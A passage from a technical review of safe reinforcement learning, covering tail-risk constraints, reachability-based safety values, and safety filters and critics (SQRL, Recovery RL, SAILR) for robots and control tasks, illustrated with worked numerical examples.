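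Each cell below gives the return and then the average cost of the worst tenth.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in all three runs on each of the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, none of the three algorithms was tail-safe. Their returns never exceeded 8, and their worst tenth of episodes had costs between 76 and 475.

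The quantile critic does not explain OQ-SAC's success. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the mean of all 16 quantiles, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. It also remained tail-safe on both tasks when they kept CVaR and removed the shift in actions. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe when they lowered its cost budget during training to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, although they tried this with only one seed. Their version of WCSAC uses CVaR but had a worst-tenth cost of 180 on Hopper. A designer can therefore try a lower mean budget before building a distributional critic.

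These comparisons depend heavily on how well each algorithm was set up. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah here but only 7 in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. Most results also come from three training runs, and each tail estimate uses ten episodes per run, which is too few to measure the risk of rarer disasters well.

### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and high in return are common. With OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within the budget, and the median return on HalfCheetah was 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of all episodes were both safe and high in return.

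This is accurate, but it comes close to restating the results. If the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, at least 90% of episodes must be within the budget, and if the average return is also high, many of those episodes must have a high return. The pattern helps diagnose a trained policy, but a designer cannot use it to predict which tasks will be difficult. Tetteh and Fleming call it an association and note that every success was in locomotion and every complete failure in navigation.

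To separate the two, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Even with a single hazard, the run broke the cost limit because 10% of episodes were so costly, although the other 90% were safe and had a high return. The run with two hazards had more safe episodes, but its worst episodes were much worse and it earned no return. Each setting was run only once, so the two-hazard result may be due to chance in training.

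Another possible explanation is the variety of the layouts. A walker that has found a gait below the speed limit can use it in every episode, while a robot in these navigation tasks has to find a new route each time and may fail on a few layouts. Yang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since WCSAC did bring the worst tenth within its limit on a navigation task where the goal and the hazards never moved, though with a lower return.

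## Requiring safety at every step

An agent can keep the average cost of its worst episodes within a budget and still commit violations in them. For a car among pedestrians, even one violation is too many. A CMDP can express this requirement as a budget of zero, since costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero means that a violation has probability zero. But Lagrangian training works badly with this budget, because the cost can never be below it and so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. Paternain and colleagues' theorem does not apply either, since no policy has an expected cost strictly below zero. As violations become rare, the agent also has fewer costs to learn from.

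Most methods that aim for no violations at all therefore estimate how close each state is to the point where a violation becomes unavoidable.

### The viable set

The viable set contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so it excludes both unsafe and irrecoverable states. If the designer knows the dynamics and the number of states is finite, a program can find the set by elimination. It starts with every state that is not unsafe, removes those from which every action leads outside the remaining set, and repeats the removal step until the set stops changing.

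When the braking car is at speed 3 with 2 free cells, full braking brings it to speed 2 with 0 free cells. This is not yet a collision, so the first round keeps the original state. The same round removes the state with speed 2 and 0 free cells, because even if the car brakes to speed 1, its next move hits the obstacle. The second round then removes the original state. The state with speed 3 and 3 free cells stays in the set.

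Each policy also has its own safe set, the states from which that policy avoids violations, which may be much smaller than the viable set. For example, a driver who never brakes will avoid a crash from only a few of the states where a crash is avoidable.

### The worst-margin value

The elimination procedure only gives a yes or no for each state. A worst-margin safety value also measures how close the agent will come to a violation. Let h(s) be the safety margin, which is negative in unsafe states. The value is the best achievable minimum of this margin over time:

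V(s) = max over policies of min over t of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s

For the car, h is the number of free cells, and −1 means that the car has gone one cell too far. At speed 3 under full braking, the margins are:

From 5 free cells: 5, 3, 2, 2, … so V = 2

From 2 free cells: 2, 0, −1, −1, … so V = −1

The viable set consists of the states where V is at least 0. V depends only on the worst moment, so good steps can't make up for a bad one, as they can under a cost budget.

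When transitions are deterministic, V satisfies a Bellman equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in this form:

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes this value numerically on a grid of states. The memory this takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, which is far too few for a walking robot.

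Learning the value from experience is ambiguous in the same way as learning an undiscounted risk. For a car that has stopped with 2 free cells, the equation reduces to V = min{2, V}, which holds for every V up to 2, including −50.

### Discounting the safety value

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed that a discounted version lets ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms approximate the value:

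V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)}

This treats the episode as if it ended at each step with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margin counts. For the stopped car, the only solution is now V = 2. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact ones and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

But the present margin is never lower than the worst margin still to come, so mixing it in can only raise the value. At speed 3 with 2 free cells and γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.61 instead of −1, which still has the right sign. At higher speeds the sign can change. A car at speed 10 needs 45 free cells to stop. With 44, it has these values:

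| γ | Discounted value | What the sign implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.6 | Safe |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | Safe |
| 0.999 | −0.84 | Doomed |
| No discounting | −1 | Doomed |

The error makes unsafe states look safe, and the common choice of γ = 0.99 is not high enough to correct it here. The usual practice is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that this improves accuracy but makes learning less stable, because the discount is also what makes it converge. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, 100 on average for λ = 0.99. It includes the network's estimate for the state after those steps only some of the time, and less often when there are more steps. Separate settings then control accuracy and stability. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the edge of the safe set better than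 one-step learning did, but it evaluates an existing policy and does not search for the safest one.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself. Applied to avoiding unsafe states in discrete time, their idea gives:

V(s) = min{h(s), γ × max over a of V(s′)}

Multiplying a negative number by γ leaves it negative, so the value of the doomed car at speed 10 stays negative even with γ = 0.9, at −0.9⁹ = −0.39. But positive margins shrink towards zero over an unlimited horizon, so every viable state gets a value of 0 and the agent can no longer distinguish a comfortable margin from a narrow one.

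### Reachability-constrained learning and RESPO

A driving agent that only maximises its safety value may leave the car parked. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) instead maximises the return subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0 for every state in the estimated viable set, where V^π is the worst margin under the agent's own policy. From all other states, the agent tries to limit the violation. Since the condition applies to each state separately, a Lagrangian version needs a multiplier λ(s) for each state instead of a single λ.

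As Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, point out, RCRL assumes that both the environment and the policy are deterministic, so that each state has exactly one future. RESPO, the algorithm that Ganai and colleagues built on their reachability estimate, drops this assumption. It uses φ(s), the probability of at least one violation, to blend two aims:

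(1 − φ(s)) × [V_r(s) − λV_c(s)] − φ(s) × V_c(s)

V_r is the expected return and V_c is the expected total cost of violations. Where φ is 0, the agent maximises its return, and λ grows until the cost is zero. Where φ is 1, the agent ignores the reward and only tries to reduce the damage. For example, a car that is certain to crash should brake even if braking brings no reward.

The blend depends on a good estimate of φ. If the estimate is too high in a safe state, the agent gives up reward for no benefit. If it is too low, the agent keeps pursuing reward when it should be limiting the damage.

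### Sauté RL

Sauté RL approaches the problem through the budget. It adds the unspent budget b to the state, so the agent can see how much cost it may still incur. Without discounting, the update is:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ, with b₀ = d

Once the remaining budget b falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward. The limit then applies to every episode, not just to the average, and the agent can become more careful as the budget runs down. With an initial budget of d = 25 and a cost of 1 per violation, the agent observes after 20 violations that it has 5 left.

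This information disappears when the budget is near zero. With d = 0.5, the agent sees b = 0.5 at every step until its first violation and −0.5 afterwards. Because b is the same for a car 50 cells from the obstacle and a car about to hit it, it adds nothing to an ordinary penalty for failure. By contrast, a worst-margin value falls before the collision, as soon as the car can no longer keep its distance.

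### The joint Bellman operator

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, do without a multiplier and put reward and safety into a single value. The agent learns two functions. The safety critic Y is the discounted worst-margin value of the agent's current policy π, with the margin multiplied by a large constant K:

Y(s, a) = (1 − γ)Kh(s) + γ min{Kh(s), E[Y(s′, π(s′))]}

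The joint value Q then uses Y as a ceiling on the task reward:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, Kh(s)} + γ min{r + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Y(s, a)}

The policy picks the action with the highest Q. If an action leads to a violation, Y is strongly negative and pulls Q down with it, however much reward the action brings. If the action is safe and K is large enough, the ceiling is too high to matter. The equation then reduces to Q = r + γE[max Q], the ordinary Bellman equation. (The full version also includes an opponent who sees each action and chooses the worst disturbance.)

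A small K makes the agent too cautious. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. One safe action has a return of 100 and an unscaled safety value of 0.5, and another has a return of 60 and a safety value of 1. With K = 100 the ceilings are 50 and 100, so the joint values are about 50 and 60, and the agent picks the worse action. With K = 1,000 both ceilings are well above the returns, so the agent picks the better action.

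#### What the proofs cover

Y depends on the policy, which depends on Q, which depends on Y. Each update converges if the other function stays fixed, but they may not converge when both functions change together. Rao and colleagues update Y much faster than Q, so Y stays close to the correct value for the current policy. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that Q then converges to values whose policy never leaves the viable set and achieves the highest return possible within it.

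The theorem has demanding conditions. The scale K must be at least:

K\* = (2 − γ)r_max / ((1 − γ)δ)

Here r_max is the largest reward, and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value in the viable set under any of the safe policies that Q may produce. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K\* is 1,010. But a car that has stopped with no free cells left is viable and has a margin of 0, so δ is zero and no finite K is enough. Rao and colleagues show that the lost return still approaches zero as K grows, provided that keeping a slightly larger margin reduces the return only slightly.

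The safety critic must also give a clearly negative value to every action that can leave the viable set. The braking car example violates this condition. If the car holds speed 10 with 54 free cells, it moves to 44 free cells and leaves the viable set, but the discounted value there under full braking is still positive (0.62 for γ = 0.99). Raising K does not help, because it multiplies the value without changing its sign. The theorem also assumes that learning settles near values that already rank safe actions above unsafe ones. It does not show that training reaches such values from an arbitrary start, or guarantee safety during training.

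Rao and colleagues used a small control problem to test how much K matters. A sliding object must stay within 1 unit of the origin, but its reward is highest at 1.2 units. With 60,379 states and nine possible accelerations, the problem was small enough for them to compute the best safe policy exactly and measure how much less return each method earned.

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
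| Best ordinary task value among viable actions | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Safety filter that intervenes only when necessary | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

None of the methods resulted in a violation. The method in the first row is not optimal, because ordinary task values include rewards beyond the limit, which the agent will never collect, but it still does better than the joint value at K = 10,000. If the designer knows the viable set, running value iteration with only the viable actions gives the best safe policy without any K. The joint operator is useful when the viable set is unknown.

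#### What the neural version achieved

JointSAC replaces the tables with neural networks. Rao and colleagues trained it on 11 balancing and locomotion tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot, using five training runs per task and 300 test episodes per run. Its average cost was 0.00 on seven tasks and at most 0.03 on the others. It earned more reward than the safety filter on ten of the 11 tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on the Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had an average cost of 153 on one HalfCheetah task. It earned more reward than JointSAC on Walker2d, 3,963 against 2,870, with a cost of 0.25.

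These results are very good, but the costs are only near zero. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the Hopper's 0.03 means that it fell in about three episodes out of 100. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the safety proof does not carry over to neural networks and that a very large K can make training unstable, so they tune K by hand. None of the 11 tasks involved navigation, where Tetteh and Fleming found costly episodes much harder to eliminate.

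### Coupled control

Lin and colleagues separate reward from safety by giving the agent two controllers that act together at every step. The regular controller chooses an action u, such as a direction, to minimise the average task cost. The emergency controller chooses an action v, such as whether to switch on a protective mode, to maximise the long-run survival rate, assuming that the regular controller chooses the most dangerous u.

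The emergency controller learns a survival value Q(s, u, v). After each step it updates:

Q(s, u, v) ← (1 − α)Q(s, u, v) + α × [s′ is safe] × max over v′ of min over u′ of Q(s′, u′, v′) / Q₀

The bracket is 1 if the next state is safe and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. Q₀ is the current estimate for one fixed combination of state and actions. Dividing by Q₀ keeps the values from shrinking to zero, and Q₀ converges to the best survival rate Λ.

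The regular controller learns more slowly, from transition probabilities that describe only the paths on which the agent survives:

P̂(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s) × e(s′) / (Λe(s))

Here e(s) is the long-run survival score of state s under a fixed choice of actions, and Λ is the corresponding survival rate. In the earlier example of an agent on a line with a failure at position 0 and a wall above position 3, the even policy had Λ = 0.901 and scores of 0.445, 0.802 and 1 at positions 1, 2 and 3. From position 2, the adjusted probability of moving up is 0.5 × 1/(0.901 × 0.802) = 0.69. From position 1, the adjusted probability of moving up is 1, because an agent that moves down fails.

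If the agent can't avoid all risk, the adjusted average cost describes only the runs that haven't failed. A policy could then have a low average cost and still fail often, so the designer has to look at Λ as well.

#### When coupled control guarantees safety

For finite problems, Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency values converge, and that the regular values also converge if they stay bounded. They assume that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under every policy, and that it keeps trying every combination of actions. The final emergency policy never leaves the safe states if every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe whatever the regular controller does.

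That condition is strong because it requires the designer's list of safe states to contain no irrecoverable ones. A list that excludes only collisions would still include the car at speed 3 with 2 free cells, so the designer would have to work out the viable set first. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of learning and without exploration, so it does not cover a policy after a finite amount of training.

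Both experiments used tabular methods, so they provide no evidence about neural networks. The first used a 5×5 grid with three unsafe cells. In "Shield" mode, the agent stays where it is whenever a move would take it into an unsafe cell, but it moves in the intended direction only 60% of the time, compared with 70% in normal mode. The second used a Safety-Gymnasium car task with a fixed layout, which Lin and colleagues reduced to 169 safe states and one unsafe state.

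Over 100 training runs per task, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and often reached the goal. RCRL and RESPO reached it less often and had high violation probabilities. The exact zero is believable because it was calculated from the known transition probabilities, not estimated from test episodes. But the environment already contained an action that prevents every violation, so the agent only had to learn when to switch it on, which is much easier than learning how to brake. The car task also broke the assumption that the agent can get from any safe state to any other, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

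### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

Many tasks end at a goal, and the agent only has to stay safe until then. In a reach-avoid problem, it must reach a target set without entering an unsafe state first. Hsu and colleagues note that even in a viable state from which the agent can reach the target, it may be unable to both stay safe and reach the target. The agent may also succeed from a state outside the viable set, because it reaches the target before the failure that would otherwise follow.

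Discounting is less harmful here because the imaginary early ending counts as a failure if it comes before the agent reaches the target, whereas in the pure safety problem it counts in the agent's favour. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ, their discounted equation never labels an unsolvable state as solvable. The labels become exact as γ approaches 1.

RC-PPO, an earlier method, handled only deterministic environments. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to random environments. The agent minimises its running cost, such as battery use, while reaching the target safely with probability at least p. If no policy can achieve p, the agent maximises the probability of reaching the target safely instead.

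The simplest certificate of success is a value that is 1 in the target, 0 in an unsafe state and γE[v(s′)] everywhere else. It never exceeds the true probability of success, but it can be far below it. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after exactly 100 steps has a value of only 0.37, which is too low to show that it meets a 90% requirement. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value by the average discount on successful paths. This gives a more useful training signal, but their argument for it is approximate, so the corrected value is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. They report lower costs and higher success rates than competing methods in MuJoCo tests.

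### Cone-constrained updates

The gradients for reward and safety often conflict. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, remove the conflicting part from both before each update. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the risk falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Removing the part of each direction that opposes the other gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Any mixture with positive weights on both, such as their sum, (0.5, 1.5), raises the return and lowers the risk.

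Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, every update made when the two objectives conflict improves both. In practice, a program has to estimate its gradients from samples, so the proof does not guarantee that every real update is an improvement. In the simplest case, their risk function is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation, or 0 if there is none. In an emergency-braking problem, the trained policy stayed safe from every starting state they tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. On four harder control tasks, violation rates were low but not zero.

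### When zero risk is impossible

In the small grid with the slippery floor, the only policy with no risk is to never attempt the crossing. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, its size has no upper limit, so the viable set may be empty.

The worst-margin value is also easy to misread in random environments. Suppose an action leads to a worst margin of 2 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 1.7, which looks safe, but the agent fails one time in ten. The safety critic of Rao and colleagues also averages over next states. They require it to be negative for every action that can leave the viable set, which rules out many problems with small chances of failure.

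If disturbances have a known maximum, such as the strongest gust a drone must withstand, the designer can model them as an opponent's moves and require the agent to stay safe even in the worst case. This guarantees safety as long as disturbances stay within that maximum, but it may leave the agent with very few allowed actions.

Otherwise, the requirement has to be a probability. For random systems, Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, treats safety as the probability of staying in the safe set forever. This works for tasks that end or settle into a safe state. A machine that runs indefinitely with some risk at every step needs a limit over a fixed period instead. For example, a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps requires a failure risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step.

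Before choosing any such limit, a designer can use the first step of Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm to find the lowest achievable risk. If that risk is too high, the designer has to change the system, for instance by lowering the car's top speed or fitting better brakes.

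## Preventing failures during training

A trained policy can have the lowest achievable risk even if the agent failed thousands of times during training. Most algorithms for constrained problems learn which states are unsafe by entering them. SMBPO replaces some of these failures with ones predicted by a learned model, but its agent still fails during training.

Another approach is a safety filter, which checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that seem too risky. The designer needs an estimate of each action's risk, a threshold, and a replacement for actions whose risk exceeds the threshold.

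### Training a safety critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). Their safety critic Q_c(s, a) is a neural network that estimates the probability of a later failure if the agent takes action a in state s. It learns from recorded steps in the same way as an ordinary action value, with the target:

1, if s is unsafe

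γ_c × Q_c(s′, a′), otherwise

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_c is a separate discount factor for safety. The critic needs only a signal that a failure has happened.

The critic's estimate of the risk of failure depends on the policy that produced the data. A random agent near a cliff will probably fall whatever it does next, so its data make even a careful step look dangerous. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent episodes in which the filter was already active. But an untrained critic tends to rate most actions as dangerous, and it would reject most of the safe ones if its training targets also assumed a filtered agent. Srinivasan and colleagues' program therefore chooses the next action a′ in those targets without the filter, although their theory assumes that the filter is on.

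### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the critic is exact and undiscounted, and the agent always finds an action below the threshold ε. The estimate for the first action covers the whole episode, so the probability of failure is at most ε. A threshold of 0.1 therefore limits the risk to 10% over the whole episode, not 10% at every step.

Discounting weakens this limit. SQRL's default settings are ε = 0.1 and γ_c = 0.7, so an action that leads to certain failure seven steps later has an estimated risk of 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08 and passes. The filter blocks actions only when failure is six steps away or closer. Six steps may be enough for a robot to regain its balance, but not for the braking car at speed 10, which can make a crash unavoidable ten moves ahead. To block that move with the same threshold, γ_c would have to be at least 0.8.

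Srinivasan and colleagues tested two values of the threshold ε in a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits and random noise in the agent's movements. With ε = 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the bridge. The threshold can control how much risk the agent takes, but the right value is hard to find. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the exact answer for a simple moving object. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both ε and γ_c before the agent starts the real task, because trying bad values there would cause failures.

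### Blocking actions with SQRL

SQRL first trains the agent on an easier task where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot. In this phase the agent favours actions just below the threshold, which helps the critic learn where the boundary lies. The agent then starts the real task with the trained critic and policy.

At each step of the real task, the agent draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold ε, and chooses among the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimated risks of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. With ε = 0.1, the agent discards the first action and chooses the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If every candidate is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The policy is also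 trained with a Lagrange multiplier to propose fewer risky actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays within ε throughout the second phase, but under assumptions they do not make in their experiments. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later. Every safe state must also have an action that can lead to another safe state, which excludes the braking car that can no longer avoid a crash. Finally, any action that can cause a failure must do so with a probability above ε. A slippery floor with a 10% chance of a fall breaks this condition if ε = 0.2.

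### Overestimating the risk

Some designers have no safe place to practise. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start on the real task with nothing but a failure signal and make the critic deliberately pessimistic. They add a term to its loss:

α × (average Q_c of recorded actions − average Q_c of the policy's actions)

Minimising this term raises the risk estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data. An action that the policy favours but the agent has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than the data alone would give. The weight α sets the size of this effect.

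*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* points out that the critic overestimates risk only on average. If its estimate is 0.1 too high in nine states out of ten and 0.5 too low in the tenth, it is still 0.04 too high on average, but the agent could fail in the tenth state.

The threshold adapts to recent results:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the highest acceptable failure rate per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.02, ε is only 0.0001. If the failure rate exceeds χ, ε is negative and no estimated probability can pass. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none does. Taken literally, this is the same action in both cases, so the threshold has no effect on the agent's choice. The limit χ still matters, because it also constrains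 the policy updates.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure rate after each update, similar to the one for CPO. They rely on the critic's overestimate to cancel the term that makes CPO's bound too loose to guarantee anything. With γ = 0.99 and a trust region of δ = 0.01, their condition requires an average overestimate of more than 28, but they cap the critic's output at 1. The guarantee would hold only with much smaller policy updates, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

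### A second policy for recovery

An agent that chooses among its own proposed actions may have no safe one to choose. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to pursue reward without regard to safety, and a separate recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate. The recovery policy acts whenever the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold.

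Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements nearby. The recordings don't have to show the task being completed, but someone still has to cause the violations under controlled conditions.

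The task policy must also learn what happens when the filter overrides it. Suppose it proposes turning left into a wall and the recovery policy backs away instead. If the training data record only the recovery action, the task policy learns nothing about its proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action, turning left, together with what happened. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded at the block task.

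### Ending the episode at each intervention

In *Recovery RL*, the task policy learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a rescue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) instead trains the task policy as if a rescue ended the episode. Its algorithm, SAILR, needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the starting states, such as one that brings a robot to a stop. The backup policy doesn't have to be good at the task or safe from every state.

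SAILR compares the proposed action with what the backup policy would do:

A(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, μ)

Q_c(s, a) is the risk if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on, and Q_c(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately. If the advantage, Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, μ), exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. In the learner's training data, the episode ends there with a reward of −1, while all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner's problem is therefore an ordinary MDP without constraints, and any standard algorithm can train it.

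A fixed limit on risk would block every action in a state where even the backup policy will probably fail. The advantage rule blocks only actions that are worse than the backup, so the learner can still try actions that might avoid failure. But the rule depends only on the probability of failure, so if a crash is certain, it does almost nothing to make the learner brake, although braking would reduce the damage.

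The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. While the filter is on, each action adds at most η to the risk of the backup policy. With discounting, the additions sum to at most η/(1 − γ).
2. Every state has at least one action that the filter allows, because the action with the lowest risk is never worse than the backup. A blocked action earns −1 and ends the episode, so the best policy never proposes one. It therefore behaves in the same way, and has the same risk, after the designer removes the filter.
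3. If the learned policy's return in the modified MDP falls short of the best by e, its risk rises by at most e.

Together, these steps give:

risk without the filter ≤ risk of the backup policy + η/(1 − γ) + e

This bound assumes that the critic never underestimates the risk of an action, and all the risks in it are discounted. If γ = 0.99, the backup policy has a risk of 1%, η = 0.0005 and e = 0.02, the bound is 1% + 5% + 2% = 8%. But returns in this problem can be as high as 100, and few training runs can be relied on to come within 0.02 of the best possible return. A larger penalty reduces the last term, which is e divided by the size of the penalty. With a reward of −100 for an intervention, a shortfall of 2 would add the same 2%.

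The filter can also rule out behaviour that earns high return. For a penalty of 1, Wagener and colleagues bound the loss of return by e + 2P/(1 − γ), where P is the discounted probability that the filter would interrupt the comparison policy. If P is 1% and γ is 0.99, the second term is 2.

### Requirements and measured failures

| Method | Needed before the task starts | Failures while learning the task |
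|---|---|---|
| SQRL | A practice task where failures are acceptable, by default for 500,000 steps | 1% in the lava task, about 5% for a walking robot |
| Conservative Safety Critics | A failure signal only | Up to 50% fewer than with earlier methods |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations and a failure signal | 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation |
| SAILR | A safe backup policy and an estimate of its risk | Orders of magnitude fewer than with CPO and two Lagrangian methods |

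The figures for SQRL exclude failures during practice, and the walking robot practised for as long as it spent on the real task. When that robot had to speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, it fell about three times as often with ordinary SAC, which had the same practice but no safety critic, as with SQRL. In a third task, a robot hand turning a cube dropped it least often with SQRL but turned it better with SAC.

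Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents generally had to fail to learn, although their walking robot started with a controller that could already stand. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite a few times early on, and their failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. The researchers also prove that if χ shrinks over time at the right rate, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long would about double the failures.

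Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with SQRL, giving both methods the same recorded violations and the same kind of critic. Recovery RL did better on the navigation tasks, and also on the block tasks when the recovery policy planned with a learned model. The comparison somewhat favours Recovery RL, because the researchers tuned the threshold and discount for it and reused those values for SQRL. In three runs on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method.

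Agents with very different numbers of successes and violations can score similarly on that ratio. The researchers add 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. A designer who needs to limit failures has to look at the separate counts.

### Limiting exploration by confidence

Mitta and colleagues block actions using their upper estimate of m-step risk rather than a critic's estimate, which doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. When an action is blocked, the agent takes a safer action where possible. The agent calculates the upper estimate by counting how often each action led to each next state, starting from counts that the designer supplies.

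If an action has only two outcomes, with counts of n_s for safe and n_u for unsafe, the agent's belief about the one-step risk has:

mean = n_u/n, with n = n_s + n_u

variance = n_s n_u/(n²(n + 1))

The upper estimate at 90% confidence is the mean plus three standard deviations:

| Starting counts (safe, unsafe) | Safe trials so far | Mean risk | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 50% | Over 100% |
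| 1, 1 | 3 | 20% | 69% |
| 1, 1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 99, 1 | 0 | 1% | 4.0% |

With a limit of 5%, the agent in the first row is not allowed to try the action, so it may never collect the 300 safe trials needed to permit it. The agent in the last row can try it immediately because the designer's starting counts are equivalent to 100 trials. The method therefore makes the designer's prior knowledge explicit, and the agent's safety depends on how accurate that knowledge is. For longer horizons, the variance is approximate, so the confidence level is too.

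### A receding-horizon critic

Counting works only when there are few states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains neural networks to predict whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The paper labels a recorded state unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps, and gives that label more weight in training the sooner the fall came.

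The method stores safe and unsafe experience separately and draws a fixed share of every training batch from each store. This keeps the critic from forgetting falls as they become rarer, as the store of catastrophes does in intrinsic fear. However, it also means the critic's output is not a true probability of falling.

Several networks each predict the probability of survival, and the filter uses the average of the lowest predictions. If five networks predict 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8, but the average of the lowest two is 0.625.

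Instead of choosing among candidates, the filter shifts the proposed action u₀ just enough to keep the safety score from falling too quickly:

u = u₀ + a × max(0, c − a·u₀)/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

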